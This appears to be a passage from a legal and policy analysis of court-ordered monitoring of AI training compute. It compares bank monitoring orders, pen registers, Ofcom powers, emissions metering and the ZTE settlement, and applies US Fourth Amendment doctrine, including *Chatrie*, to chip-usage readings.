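Oracle, which owns the hardware at Abilene, could have sent an authority a daily count of chip-hours during the August pause. If OpenAI had switched the chips off, the count would have supported its claim. More probably, OpenAI would have moved them to other research or to serving users, and the total would hardly have changed. The authority could not have told a genuine pause from a false one without knowing what each group of chips was doing. Even a tenth of Abilene's planned November capacity, if hidden, could perform about 5 × 10^25 FLOP in two weeks at 40% utilisation,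 five times the EU threshold.

The run on hold would have been harder to check, because an authority would have needed readings from every site large enough to host it. Combining an embedded evaluator's access with the provider's readings would work better than relying on either alone. The evaluator could see from OpenAI's schedule of computing jobs which ones had stopped, and the readings could show whether that schedule accounted for all the chips in use.

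### An international agreement

In a newspaper column, *Legislation to control AI is promising*, the campaigner Kyler argues that national laws can't protect the public from AI without an enforceable international agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, measured in FLOP. Because the countries would not trust one another, they would track AI chips and verify how the chips were used.

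This is standing compute monitoring on a far larger scale than anything in the US bills. It would cover companies not suspected of wrongdoing, and the information would be used to reassure other governments. Court orders could still be used, for example when a company refused to provide readings to the country where it operated. The main obstacle is political, because the two countries that would have to lead the agreement are also competing to build the most capable systems.

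The table compares the main schemes with a court order, which appears in the last row as an illustration.

| Scheme | Continuing data | Who receives it | Approval before collection | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Ongoing access to the developer, with no required compute feed | Verifier, then Commerce | None for each request; Commerce licenses the verifier | Very large developers only; confidentiality rules |
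| AI Kill Switch Act (pending) | Possibly telemetry, to confirm a shutdown | DHS | None; court review afterwards | Only after a serious incident |
| Sanders and Casar bill (pending) | Monitoring throughout a system's life, by an unstated method | New federal agency | None described | None described |
| Customer identification (proposed) | Updated customer records | Provider, then government | None | Identity, with little or nothing on computing use |
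| Embedded evaluators (promised) | Possible | Evaluator | Developer's consent | Terms agreed with the developer |
| White House Accord (signed) | None reported | External auditor | Companies' consent | No legal force |
| Agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues | Yes, on chips and their use | Participating countries | Treaty rules, with no individual order | Large training runs and the chips needed for them |
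| Compute monitoring order (illustration) | Yes | Authority named in the order | Judge | One subject, specified data and a fixed period |

### The case for standing or voluntary monitoring

Supporters of standing monitoring can point out that it is already running when training starts, whereas a run on the whole of Abilene could pass 10^26 FLOP before a judge granted an order. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. Standing monitoring can also catch honest mistakes, such as a developer badly underestimating how much computing power its run will use. Investigators would have no reason to suspect that developer, so nobody would apply for an order.

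Expertise is another advantage. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods as the technology changes, whereas detailed rules in a statute go out of date. A judge may see only one or two compute cases in a career. Voluntary schemes can also begin without waiting for Congress, and companies may be more open with an evaluator they have invited than with investigators.

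These are good reasons to have standing monitoring, but they don't remove the need for court orders. A verifier under the FRONTIER Act would rely on what the developer showed it. If the developer had rented an extra cluster and left it out of its records, the verifier would have no power to question the cluster's owner. A court could order that owner to supply readings without telling the developer. Voluntary access is also weakest when a company has something to hide, because that company has the most reason to withdraw it. A compulsory feed from every developer would avoid both problems, but it would give the government the commercial secrets of companies that had done nothing wrong.

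Court approval also makes it harder for an agency to drop a case quietly. Lau and colleagues describe a New York Times report about Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that Commerce Department agents were investigating for suspected chip smuggling. Months into the investigation, Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, and the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, and in November Commerce put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies. If the agents had needed a judge's order, there would at least be a court record of what they had asked for and why.

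A sensible design would use both approaches. The law could require compute providers to keep dated records of their large customers' usage, without sending those records to anyone. Given enough evidence, a judge could order a provider to hand over its records of a run so far and supply new ones daily. This would answer much of Germer's objection, because the records would exist before anyone became suspicious, but it would still miss a run that nobody had thought to question.

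### Opposition to new federal controls

President Trump has resisted recent calls for more government oversight, including from the heads of leading AI companies. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who supports safety rules, told Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that the argument he hears against them is competition with China. If rules slowed American developers but not Chinese ones, the United States could lose its lead without making the world any safer. This is a serious objection to the pause that Sanders and Casar want. It applies less to compute monitoring, which does not slow a run, although a leak of the readings could still help a competitor.

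Some opponents of the federal bills want more regulation. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a longer draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO trade union federation were among the critics of the draft's plan to override state laws, while two technology trade groups supported the draft. Lieu and his fellow co-chairs of a House commission on AI said that the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Fathom welcomed the FRONTIER Act but wants the government to be able to act before a catastrophe is imminent.

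The bills by Obernolte and Trahan, by Lieu and Moran, and by Sanders and Casar were still pending in November. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act that month and a full House vote in December. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The midterm elections have improved the prospects for new controls. Democrats won at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats. But most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A compute monitoring law would therefore need some Republican support in the Senate even if Trump would sign it.

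## Choosing a legal model from existing monitoring powers

The UK account monitoring order is the best starting point for a compute monitoring order. It provides for a judge, a named respondent, a description of the information, a delivery timetable and an end date. But Parliament designed it for banks, which hold records of other people's money. A developer that runs its own cluster would be reporting on itself, and might first have to install the equipment to do so. Other monitoring laws deal with that situation better.

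### The UK order, clause by clause

Schedule 6A of the *Terrorism Act 2000* sets out the order in seven short paragraphs. A police officer or, since 2017, a counter-terrorism financial investigator applies for it, except in Scotland, where the procurator fiscal (the public prosecutor) does. The judge is a Circuit judge in England and Wales, a Crown Court judge in Northern Ireland and a sheriff in Scotland. The officer may apply *ex parte*, meaning without the other side present, and the judge can hear the application in private.

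The application must name the bank and the account holder and describe the information wanted. It can cover all the person's accounts at that bank, accounts of a particular kind or a single account, including joint accounts. For compute, the equivalents might be all the hardware a developer rents from one provider, hardware of one type, or a single cluster. Like monitoring a joint account, monitoring a site with several users, such as Colossus 2, would also reveal what the others were doing unless the order made the provider separate each user's readings.

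A compute law should avoid an ambiguity in the schedule. The bank must supply information of the kind described in the *application*, and the officer can vary that description, but it is unclear whether the officer can still do so after the judge has made the order. A court would probably decide that the officer can't, because a separate paragraph gives the court the power to vary orders. But if the officer could, a compute law with the same wording would let an officer widen an order from chip-hours to network traffic without going back to the judge. Section 370 of the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* avoids the doubt by tying the bank's duty to the description in the order itself.

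Under Schedule 6A the order also sets the period, the manner and place of delivery, and the time or times by which the information must arrive. The period can last up to 90 days from the day the judge makes the order, so any delay in serving the order or setting up a feed uses up part of it. The schedule has no renewal clause, so an officer who needed longer would presumably have to apply for a new order.

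The officer or "any person affected by the order" can ask the court to vary or discharge it. That includes the account holder, but they can't challenge an order they don't know about. The bank is therefore the only likely challenger, and it has little reason to pay lawyers to protect one customer's privacy. A compute provider might have a stronger reason to challenge an order if a single developer rented an entire site.

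Under the last two paragraphs, the order overrides any restriction on disclosing information, so a bank can't refuse because it has promised its customer confidentiality. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland the order also has the same effect as a court order, so a bank that ignores it risks punishment for contempt.

In return, prosecutors generally can't use the bank's answers as evidence against it in criminal proceedings. The exceptions are contempt proceedings, certain forfeiture proceedings after the bank's own conviction for financing terrorism, and a trial in which the bank gives evidence that contradicts its earlier answer. The last exception applies only if the bank's side raised the matter first. These rules suit a respondent that nobody suspects, but they would cause problems if the respondent were also the subject of the investigation.

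### How the delivery times decide how live the data is

Under the schedule's wording, a judge could order a bank to report every hour or only once, on the 90th day.

Suppose a 90-day compute order takes effect at the start of a Monday, just as a training run begins. The table covers two such runs, both at 40% utilisation, and shows the delay between each run passing 10^26 FLOP and the authority receiving a reading that shows it.

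| Delivery times in the order | All of Abilene | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Within an hour of the end of each hour | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| By noon each day, for the day before | 15 hours | 30 hours |
| By noon each Monday, for the week before | 4.6 days | 6.2 days |
| Once, at the end of day 90 | 87 days | 61 days |

The smaller cluster has the longer delay in the first three rows only because it happens to cross the threshold early on a Tuesday morning, soon after one weekly delivery and almost a full day before the next midnight. The order in the last row would be little better than a production order made after the run.

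A compute order should set the interval between readings as well as the interval between deliveries. Otherwise, a provider could send a file every hour that contained only the previous day's average. The UK wording also assumes separate deliveries, so it is less suited to a permanently open connection, though a judge could approximate one by requiring a file every few minutes.

### Section 370 and the Australian orders

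Section 370 has the same 90-day limit and almost the same wording on delivery times, but officers can use it in fewer cases. The application must state that the account holder is the subject of a confiscation, civil recovery, money laundering or exploitation proceeds investigation. Exploitation proceeds are profits that criminals make from telling the story of their crimes. Officers can't use the order in investigations into detained cash, frozen funds or, under a recent amendment, cryptoassets.

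Parliament has chosen the eligible investigations one by one, so a court would be unlikely to add investigations into compute thresholds to the list. Both UK powers also apply only to financial institutions, which excludes companies that rent out chips.

Australia had monitoring orders more than a decade before the UK. They appear in *Proceeds of Crime No. 87, 1987*, along with a ban on revealing them. Under current federal law, a judge who finds reasonable grounds to suspect a serious offence can order a bank to report transactions through an account or on a prepaid card for up to three months.

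The monitored period can't begin before the bank receives notice of the order. If the same rule applied to compute and an authority served an order ten days into a run on 100,000 H100s, the feed would omit the roughly 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP already performed, more than three times the EU threshold. The authority would need a production order for the earlier records, unless the compute law let one order cover both those records and the feed.

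Australian law requires a monitoring order to state the form and manner of delivery, but it doesn't separately require delivery times. A judge could presumably include them under "manner". For compute, it would be safer to follow the UK and require every order to state delivery times.

Two Australian protections are worth copying. The first is that nobody can sue a bank or its staff for complying with an order, or for doing something they mistakenly believed it required. A compute provider might need that defence if it sent a few hours of readings from outside the period in the order and a customer sued. The second is that making a misleading statement in an application is a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, which matters when the judge hears only the applicant's side.

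The Australian Capital Territory's *Proceeds of Crime Act 1991* provided for a similar order, and Saint Lucia's version, published by its Attorney General's Chambers, uses most of the same wording. Both cover information "obtained by the institution" about transactions. A bank obtains that information whenever it moves money, so an order only requires it to pass on what it already has, not to measure anything new.

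### The US pen register order

A pen register was originally a device that recorded the numbers dialled from a telephone line. US law now uses the term for devices that record dialling, routing and addressing data for phone or internet traffic. This data includes who contacted whom and when, but not the content of the communication.

The U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* sets out the rules. A government lawyer applies under oath and certifies that the information is likely to be relevant to a current criminal investigation. If the certificate is in order, the court must grant the application, so the judicial check is much weaker than in the UK or Australia. An order lasts up to 60 days, and the court can extend it by up to 60 days at a time, each time on a new application.

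The distinction between addressing data and content is useful for monitoring compute. It would permit the collection of chip counts and running times, but not users' questions or the model's weights. The comparison isn't perfect, because a telephone number reveals nothing about the words spoken, whereas very detailed hardware readings might reveal something about how a developer trains its models. Such readings could therefore be sensitive even if they are classed as metadata.

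A federal pen register order also applies to any communications provider in the United States whose help is needed, even one the order doesn't name. A provider that receives the order can ask for written confirmation that it must comply. The UK order, by contrast, applies to one specified bank. The American approach would suit a developer such as Anthropic, which uses sites owned by several companies. Officers could serve the same order on each provider as they discovered it, without losing days to a new application. The danger is that officers would decide who had to comply. A compute law could limit this by requiring them to tell the judge promptly about every provider they added.

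Pen register law also governs how data is collected. The provider, a landlord or anyone else the court directs must supply the facilities and technical help needed to install the device, with as little disruption to the service as possible. If an agency attaches its own device to a public data network, it must record who installed it, who used it and when, how they configured it and what it collected. The agency must give the court that record, under seal, within 30 days after the order ends. The same requirement would be a good safeguard for any compute order that puts monitoring software inside a data centre, because the judge could compare what officials collected with what the order allowed.

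Under *18 USC 3125*, officials can start monitoring without a court order in some emergencies, but they must stop if a court doesn't approve it within 48 hours. A similar rule would help with very fast runs. The whole Abilene site could perform about 7 × 10^25 FLOP in 48 hours, so waiting two days for a hearing could mean missing most of a run to 10^26 FLOP. Officials might be tempted to call every case an emergency, so the law would have to define one narrowly.

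The U.S. Department of Justice's *Unauthorized Installation or Use of Pen Registers and Trap and Trace Devices* explains that US law generally bans using a pen register without a court order. A compute-monitoring law would need a similar ban, because otherwise an authority could bypass the court by asking a willing provider for the same feed.

### Ofcom's power to watch a service operate

Some regulators can require live monitoring without a judge's approval each time. For example, under section 100 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, the UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, can require an online service to let an authorised person view its systems remotely. That person can view information showing in real time how an algorithm or feature operates, or see the results of a test as the company runs it. Ofcom must use the power proportionately and can't demand legally privileged material.

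Ofcom's *Online Safety Information Powers Guidance* (2025) describes a more limited form of monitoring than a live feed. An official authorised by Ofcom's board, typically a project director, decides whether to use it. Ofcom normally sends the company a draft first, so that it can comment on the technical steps, and must then give at least seven days' notice. Ofcom expects screen sharing on a video call to be enough in most cases. Its staff can watch the service but can't control it, and Ofcom expects to use the power mainly in serious or complex cases. A company that doesn't comply commits an offence.

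"Real time" here therefore means watching an arranged demonstration. That works for an algorithm that will behave in much the same way next week, but it works badly for a training run, because the whole Abilene site could pass 10^26 FLOP more than twice in seven days. Leaving out the judge also doesn't always make a power faster, since a UK judge can hear an application for an account monitoring order without notifying the bank.

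Section 100 lets Ofcom require a company to "obtain or generate" information, which is more useful for monitoring compute than the viewing power. Under an order with the same wording, a compute provider that didn't record utilisation would have to start doing so. Under an order modelled on banking law, it might truthfully answer that it had no such records.

### Emissions meters

The US Clean Air Act has rules for companies that measure their own emissions. Under the U.S. Code's *Monitoring, reporting, and recordkeeping requirements*, the owner and operator of a covered source, such as a power plant, must install and run continuous emissions meters on each affected unit and check the quality of the data. Another section lets the head of the Environmental Protection Agency require an emission source to use monitoring equipment "on a one-time, periodic or continuous basis".

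The eCFR's *General operating requirements* sets out the detailed rules. The operator must certify the meters and keep them running whenever the unit burns fuel, except during work such as calibration and repair. Each gas monitor must be able to take a reading at least every 15 minutes, and the operator turns the readings into hourly averages. If a monitor doesn't produce enough readings for a valid hour, the operator must fill the gap with an estimate, using a prescribed method. Other parts of the regulations govern when operators report, so a regulator can have an unbroken record even if the data is old when it arrives.

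The rule on missing hours is especially relevant when a developer monitors its own cluster. If a gap counted as zero, the developer would gain from a broken meter. A compute law could instead assume that every chip ran at peak speed during an unexplained gap. For 100,000 H100s, a missing day would then add about 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP to the total, compared with the 3.4 × 10^24 expected at 40% utilisation. This would give the developer a strong reason to repair the meter. The rule would need an exception for verified shutdowns, because otherwise a power cut could push the recorded total for a harmless run over a threshold.

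Emissions metering is a poor model for deciding *when* to monitor a developer. Every covered plant must meter its emissions for as long as it operates, whether or not anyone suspects the owner of wrongdoing. Emissions data is also less sensitive than a developer's training schedule, since a competitor learns little from a power station's sulphur dioxide readings.

### The coordinator inside ZTE

The case of ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, shows how far monitoring can go when a company has little choice. In 2017 ZTE admitted breaking US export controls, including by supplying equipment to Iran. It then falsely told the US government that it had disciplined, or would discipline, the employees involved. In April 2018 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) banned it from receiving US exports.

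The June 2018 *Superseding Settlement Agreement* between the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and ZTE required the company to accept a special compliance coordinator for ten years, whom BIS would choose and ZTE would pay. The coordinator would have full access to staff, records, systems and facilities connected with export compliance, and the parties expected the coordinator to have at least six assistants. If ZTE objected to the coordinator's actions, BIS would make the final decision. ZTE also gave up its right to challenge the agreement in court.

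The U.S. Department of Commerce (2018) announced in August that it had named Roscoe Howard, a former federal prosecutor, as ZTE's coordinator. A district court had appointed ZTE's previous monitor, according to Compliance Week's *The ZTE Department of Commerce monitor*, but Howard answered to the department.

Commerce promised monitoring "on a real-time basis" in an announcement reprinted in AJOT's *ZTE Board, Management Changes and Strictest BIS Compliance Requirements Ever*. The agreement required the coordinator to report at least quarterly in the first year and at least twice a year after that, although BIS could ask for more. The regulator learns about problems only when the person inside the company reports them, even though that person may see them as they happen.

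The agreement had unusually strong penalties. ZTE had to put $400 million into an escrow account, and if it broke the terms, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could claim that money and bring back the export ban. After ZTE paid another $1 billion and funded the account, BIS lifted the ban but left the ten-year probation in place.

This is a poor model for investigating a suspicion, because the government's leverage came from violations that ZTE had already admitted. It could work as a penalty for a developer that had hidden a large run or falsified its readings. It would be better for a court to impose the penalty than for the government to negotiate it in a private settlement, since a company facing ruin may agree to almost anything.

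### The models compared

| Model | Prior approval | Duration | Content or metadata | Secrecy | Remedy if disobeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK account monitoring orders | Judge | Up to 90 days | Account and transaction details | Tipping-off offences elsewhere in the law | Contempt of court |
| Australian federal monitoring order | Judge | Up to three months | Transaction details | Offence to reveal the order without permission | Up to six months in prison, a fine or both |
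| US pen register order | Judge, who must accept a valid certificate | Up to 60 days, renewable | Dialling, routing and addressing data only | Order sealed; provider must keep it secret | Contempt of court |
| Ofcom remote viewing | Ofcom official | As the notice requires, usually an arranged session | Systems in operation, possibly with some personal data | Provider knows in advance | Criminal offence and action by Ofcom |
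| US emissions meters | None for each plant; the duty is in the law | Whenever the unit burns fuel | Measured quantities of pollution | None | Penalties under the Clean Air Act |
| ZTE coordinator | Company's agreement with BIS | Ten years | Almost any compliance record or system | None; ZTE had to tell its staff | $400 million penalty and an export ban |

### What carries over to a compute provider

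When a developer rents its chips, the provider takes the bank's place, and most of the UK order would apply with few changes. A judge could name the provider, the developer, the cluster and the delivery times. The law would still need to redefine the respondent and add the wider reach of the pen register order and the Australian protection from lawsuits.

The power to "obtain or generate" information would fill the largest gap. A bank's records are the transactions themselves, and they are exact to the penny. A provider's bill may show only that a customer rented 100,000 chips for a month, leaving the authority to guess how hard they worked. An illustrative main clause, which is not law anywhere, could read:

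> For the period stated in the order, the respondent must obtain or generate the information described in the order and provide it to the named authority at intervals no longer than those stated.

This clause would make the order more expensive and more intrusive than a bank order, so the judge should know what the respondent already records before deciding what else to require. The clause should not be used to make a provider break into its customer's systems. Ofcom similarly accepts that it can't use its viewing power to make infrastructure companies weaken encryption.

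Building a data feed also takes time. If a provider needed three weeks to build one, and a run on 100,000 H100s started on the day of the order, the first reading would arrive about eight days before the run passed 10^26 FLOP. A run on the whole Abilene site would have passed that figure more than two weeks before the first reading. Starting the 90 days at the first delivery would preserve the length of the monitoring but would not recover the missing weeks. A standing duty on large providers to keep basic usage records would help more, because an order could then take effect almost at once.

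Penalties would need to be much larger than those in the Australian Capital Territory's 1991 law, which set a maximum fine of $100,000 for a bank that knowingly disobeyed a monitoring order. At an assumed $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent, renting the whole Abilene site would cost about $2 million an hour, so even if the fine were in US dollars, it would cover about three minutes' rent. A fine based on turnover, as in the EU's AI Act, would be harder to treat as a business expense.

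### When the developer owns the cluster

Several parts of the bank model would not work if the company receiving the order were also the one being monitored, as Meta would be at Prometheus. An ex parte hearing would prevent Meta from changing its plans before the judge decided, but that advantage would end once Meta received the order. Meta might also have to build the feed itself.

The UK rule that a bank's answers generally cannot be used against it at a criminal trial would be the most serious problem. If a law made it a crime to exceed a compute limit but copied this rule word for word, prosecutors would generally be unable to use readings Meta had supplied against it, even if they proved that Meta had trained an illegal model. Those readings would be the best evidence of the crime. Regulators might still use them to impose civil penalties.

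A drafter could keep the protection for independent providers and remove it for developers that report on themselves. Alternatively, the drafter could protect written explanations but not automatic readings. The drafter would need to check either choice against constitutional and human-rights law, because the state would be forcing a suspect to produce evidence.

For these developers, the emissions rules are a better guide to measurement. The law could require tested meters, regular calibration, a fixed method for filling gaps in the data and access for inspectors. An independent technician could install the meters, and the electricity supplier could provide a rough check on the readings. If the site drew full power while the developer reported idle chips, the authority would have a reason to send inspectors.

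As with providers' usage records, the readings could stay on site until a judge ordered the developer to start sending them to the authority. The emissions rules would then serve as the model for the equipment, and the account monitoring order as the model for access. Developers under no suspicion would have to pay for meters that might never be used, though they may accept that cost more readily than a permanent feed to the government.

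## Meeting constitutional and human-rights limits on searches

If a developer rents its chips, a US order for data on its chip-hours probably wouldn't count as a search of the developer. An order for its code, training data or model weights almost certainly would, and officials would need a warrant. The harder cases involve very detailed hardware readings and developers that own their chips.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches and seizures of people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects". It restricts the government and anyone acting for it, and it protects companies as well as individuals. A court asks whether the government has carried out a search and, if so, whether the search was reasonable. The newest guidance is the Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026, which was about the location of a man's phone. No court appears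 to have applied it to a company's computing.

### Records that a customer gives to a company

Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), US courts have generally found a search when officials intrude on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Under the *third-party doctrine*, people may lose that expectation when they voluntarily give information to a business. The doctrine comes from two cases, one about a bank and the other about a telephone company.

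In *United States v. Miller* (1976), investigators obtained a man's cheques and deposit slips from his bank. The Court held that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them, because he had chosen to give the bank the information and its staff saw it in the course of their work. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the numbers a man dialled from his home telephone. The police, who had no warrant, had asked the telephone company to start recording them. *Smith* resembles a compute monitoring order quite closely, since the police wanted live data about a customer's use of a company's equipment.

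*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the doctrine. Police investigating a series of robberies had ordered a phone company to hand over a week of records showing which masts a suspect's phone had connected to. The Court held that this was a search because a record of someone's movements reveals far more about their life than their cheques or dialled numbers do. It also reasoned that phone users don't share their location in any ordinary sense, since phones produce the record automatically and modern life is very difficult without a phone.

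### What the Court decided in Chatrie

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. The police had no suspect, so they obtained a warrant requiring Google to give them data about phones within 150 metres of the building. A Google service called Location History recorded each user's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres. Google gave the police anonymous data on 19 users for the hour around the robbery, then two hours of movements for nine of them, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

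The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search, and that Chatrie had chosen to switch the service on. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of the nine Supreme Court justices, rejected both arguments. She reasoned that if the Fourth Amendment covers a type of information, the amount collected doesn't matter, just as an officer who opens a front door slightly and sees only a rug has still searched the house. She also thought that people don't give up their privacy merely by using ordinary phone services that store data with a technology company.

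Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search, but his test was whether the data belonged to Chatrie. He thought it did, because Chatrie could edit it, delete it and, under his agreement with Google, keep others out.

Lawyers disagree about how far the decision reaches. Justice Samuel Alito, who dissented, predicted "seismic waves" through Fourth Amendment law. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* calls the decision mainly a modest expansion of *Carpenter*. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* notes that *Miller* and *Smith* are still good law. The law firm expects courts to be more willing to protect material that users treat as their own or that reveals their personal activities.

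### Applying these cases to rented chips

Lu argued in 2025, before *Chatrie*, that the Fourth Amendment probably doesn't protect data such as how much computing a customer bought or the customer's usage logs. She compared this data to dialled numbers and the addresses on an email, which service providers use for routine business. She thought encrypted material stored with a provider would remain protected.

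Her argument about usage figures still looks sound. Suppose a court ordered Amazon to report how many chips Anthropic used at New Carlisle each day. The figures might reveal Anthropic's commercial plans, but they wouldn't show where anyone slept, worshipped or saw a doctor. Anthropic would also know that Amazon counted its chips, because Amazon can't bill accurately without some record of usage. Both reasons the Court gave in *Carpenter* are therefore much weaker here.

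A developer could reply that it has no real choice about sharing the figures, since few companies can afford to build a data centre for frontier training. This is reasonable, but it is also hard to run a business without a bank account, and the Court has left *Miller* in place. The developer might also rely on Kagan's statement that the amount of information doesn't matter, but that principle applies only after a court has decided that the Fourth Amendment protects that type of information.

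*Chatrie* may do more to protect detailed hardware readings. The Supreme Court relied partly on *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), which held that officers had carried out a search when they used a thermal imager to measure the heat coming from a house, even though they never went inside. A developer could argue by analogy that taking temperature and power readings from each chip every second would also be a search, because the readings would let officials work out what was happening inside its model. The analogy has limits because the law protects homes more strongly than business premises and the owner of a data centre already monitors its own hardware. Collecting a daily total would be much easier to defend than collecting readings every second.

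It could also matter whether the provider already collected the figures. Lu's argument rests partly on providers recording usage for their own purposes. A law requiring a provider to "obtain or generate" new readings, like the illustrative clause in the previous section, would weaken that part of her argument. *Smith* would help the government, because the telephone company in that case had also started recording at the request of the police. But callers had to give the company the numbers it recorded in order to make a call, whereas a developer doesn't have to give its provider a reading of how hard each chip is working.

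#### Encrypted code and data

Lu compares encrypting a file with locking a briefcase, which courts have treated as evidence that the owner expects privacy. The legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued instead that encryption is more like writing in a foreign language, and that someone who translates a letter hasn't searched it. Other writers reply that a person can learn a language but can't normally guess an encryption key, so encryption keeps people out as a lock does.

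*Chatrie* strengthens Lu's conclusion but does not settle the argument about encryption. Kagan cited emails, documents, photographs and calendars as examples of material that people reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores it. A developer's source code and training data are business documents, not personal ones, but courts would probably treat them the same way. Gorsuch's approach leads to the same result, since a developer can normally change or delete its own files and exclude other people from them. The developer has much less control over the provider's billing records.

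Some courts give digital records less protection when the user has done nothing to keep them private. Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, cites *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*, in which Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches. A developer that left its training logs unencrypted on a rented server would have a weaker privacy claim than one that encrypted them and held the only key.

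The rental contract may also matter, although courts disagree about how much. A federal court in California found that a man consented to Microsoft scanning his files when he accepted its terms of service. But in *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that customers could still expect privacy in their emails even though the provider's terms allowed it to access them. Lu finds that the terms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google leave customers in control of their data and contain no notice that the provider will monitor content for the police. A compute law therefore shouldn't assume that customers have consented.

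### When officials need a warrant

A search in a criminal investigation normally requires a warrant from a neutral judge or magistrate, who must find probable cause. The Supreme Court describes probable cause as a "fair probability" that the search will produce evidence of a crime. The warrant must also describe precisely what officials may look for, and judges usually consider the area and period it covers.

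The need for probable cause could make it hard to get a criminal warrant to enforce a compute threshold. Training a model with more than 10^26 operations isn't a crime under the California, New York or Illinois laws, so investigators would need evidence of some other offence, such as lying to a federal agency or breaking export controls. Congress could create a new offence, but until it did, a criminal warrant would be of little use for checking whether a developer had crossed a threshold.

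If the Fourth Amendment protected the data, a court order weaker than a warrant wouldn't be enough. The law firm ZwillGen concludes that, after *Chatrie*, the government can't demand phone location data using subpoenas and court orders that lack probable cause and a precise description. The same would probably be true of encrypted model weights. Under the US pen register rules, a judge must accept a valid certificate from a government lawyer. A compute law copied from those rules could therefore cover basic usage figures but not a developer's files.

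The Supreme Court didn't decide whether the warrant in *Chatrie* was valid, and sent that question back to the Fourth Circuit. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, thought at least part of it was invalid. The warrant let officers choose which users to investigate further without returning to the magistrate. The officers originally wanted more data on all 19 users, and narrowed the list only because Google insisted.

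This criticism matters for an order that officers can serve on new providers as they discover them. The order would carry little constitutional risk if it covered only the number of chips a developer rented, but if it covered files, officers would be choosing new places to search without a judge's approval. A safer rule would let officers order a new provider to preserve its data at once, but require them to return to the judge before seeing any of it.

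Officials can sometimes search without a warrant in an emergency. A run approaching a compute threshold probably wouldn't qualify unless officials also had evidence of serious and immediate danger. Prosecutors can sometimes use evidence even when officials made a mistake in getting it. The trial judge in Chatrie's case thought the warrant was unlawful but allowed the data in court because the officers had reasonably relied on it. The Supreme Court left that part of the case open too.

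### Rules for inspecting businesses

A developer that owns its cluster hasn't shared its records with a compute provider, so the third-party doctrine is little help to the government. An order for usage logs from Meta's Prometheus cluster, for example, would demand Meta's own papers. Government inspectors have long faced the same difficulty with homes, factories and hotels.

*Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967) arose after a San Francisco tenant refused to let housing inspectors into his home without a warrant. The US Supreme Court agreed that they needed one, but it didn't require them to suspect a problem in his flat. A judge could issue what lawyers call an *administrative warrant*, based on reasonable standards for the whole area, such as the age of the buildings or the time since the last inspection.

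The Court applied a similar rule to workplaces in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978). It sided with the owner of an Idaho electrical and plumbing business who had turned away a federal safety inspector who had no warrant. It also said that inspectors could get a warrant without probable cause in the criminal sense if they showed that they had chosen the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria.

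A compute regulator could use the same idea. For example, Congress might let it inspect ten of the country's largest clusters each year, chosen by lottery. A judge would check that the regulator had followed the plan, without asking whether any owner had done something wrong. Like standing monitoring, this could catch honest mistakes. But *Barlow's* concerned a visit to a workplace, and a court might want stronger reasons before approving 90 days of continuous readings.

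Inspectors need no warrant at all in a few closely regulated industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Court upheld a police inspection of a Brooklyn junkyard under a law designed to combat car theft. It set three conditions for such inspections:

- The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
- Inspections without a warrant must be necessary for the regulations to work.
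- The law must tell owners to expect inspections and limit when, where and how officials carry them out.

AI development probably isn't a closely regulated industry yet. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court said it had recognised only four: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a junkyard. It refused to add hotels, although they need licences and follow many local rules. California's law on frontier developers is new and relies mainly on disclosure. A federal licensing scheme with regular inspections would give the government a better argument that AI development is closely regulated.

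*Patel* is also relevant to how a company can challenge an order. Los Angeles required hotels to keep records of their guests and show them to the police on demand, and the police could arrest an owner who refused. The Court found the demand unconstitutional because owners had no chance of *precompliance review*, in which a neutral decision-maker reviews a demand before the owner can be punished for refusing it. The hotels didn't challenge the duty to keep the records, so the case offers some support for requiring compute providers to keep usage records that officials can't see without further approval.

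The hotels won by relying on their own rights, not their guests'. Similarly, Oracle might object to handing over its records of OpenAI's computing even if OpenAI had no Fourth Amendment claim. A warrant based on probable cause can take effect before the company has had a chance to object. If an order rested on less than probable cause, it would be safer to give the company that chance before it faced any penalty.

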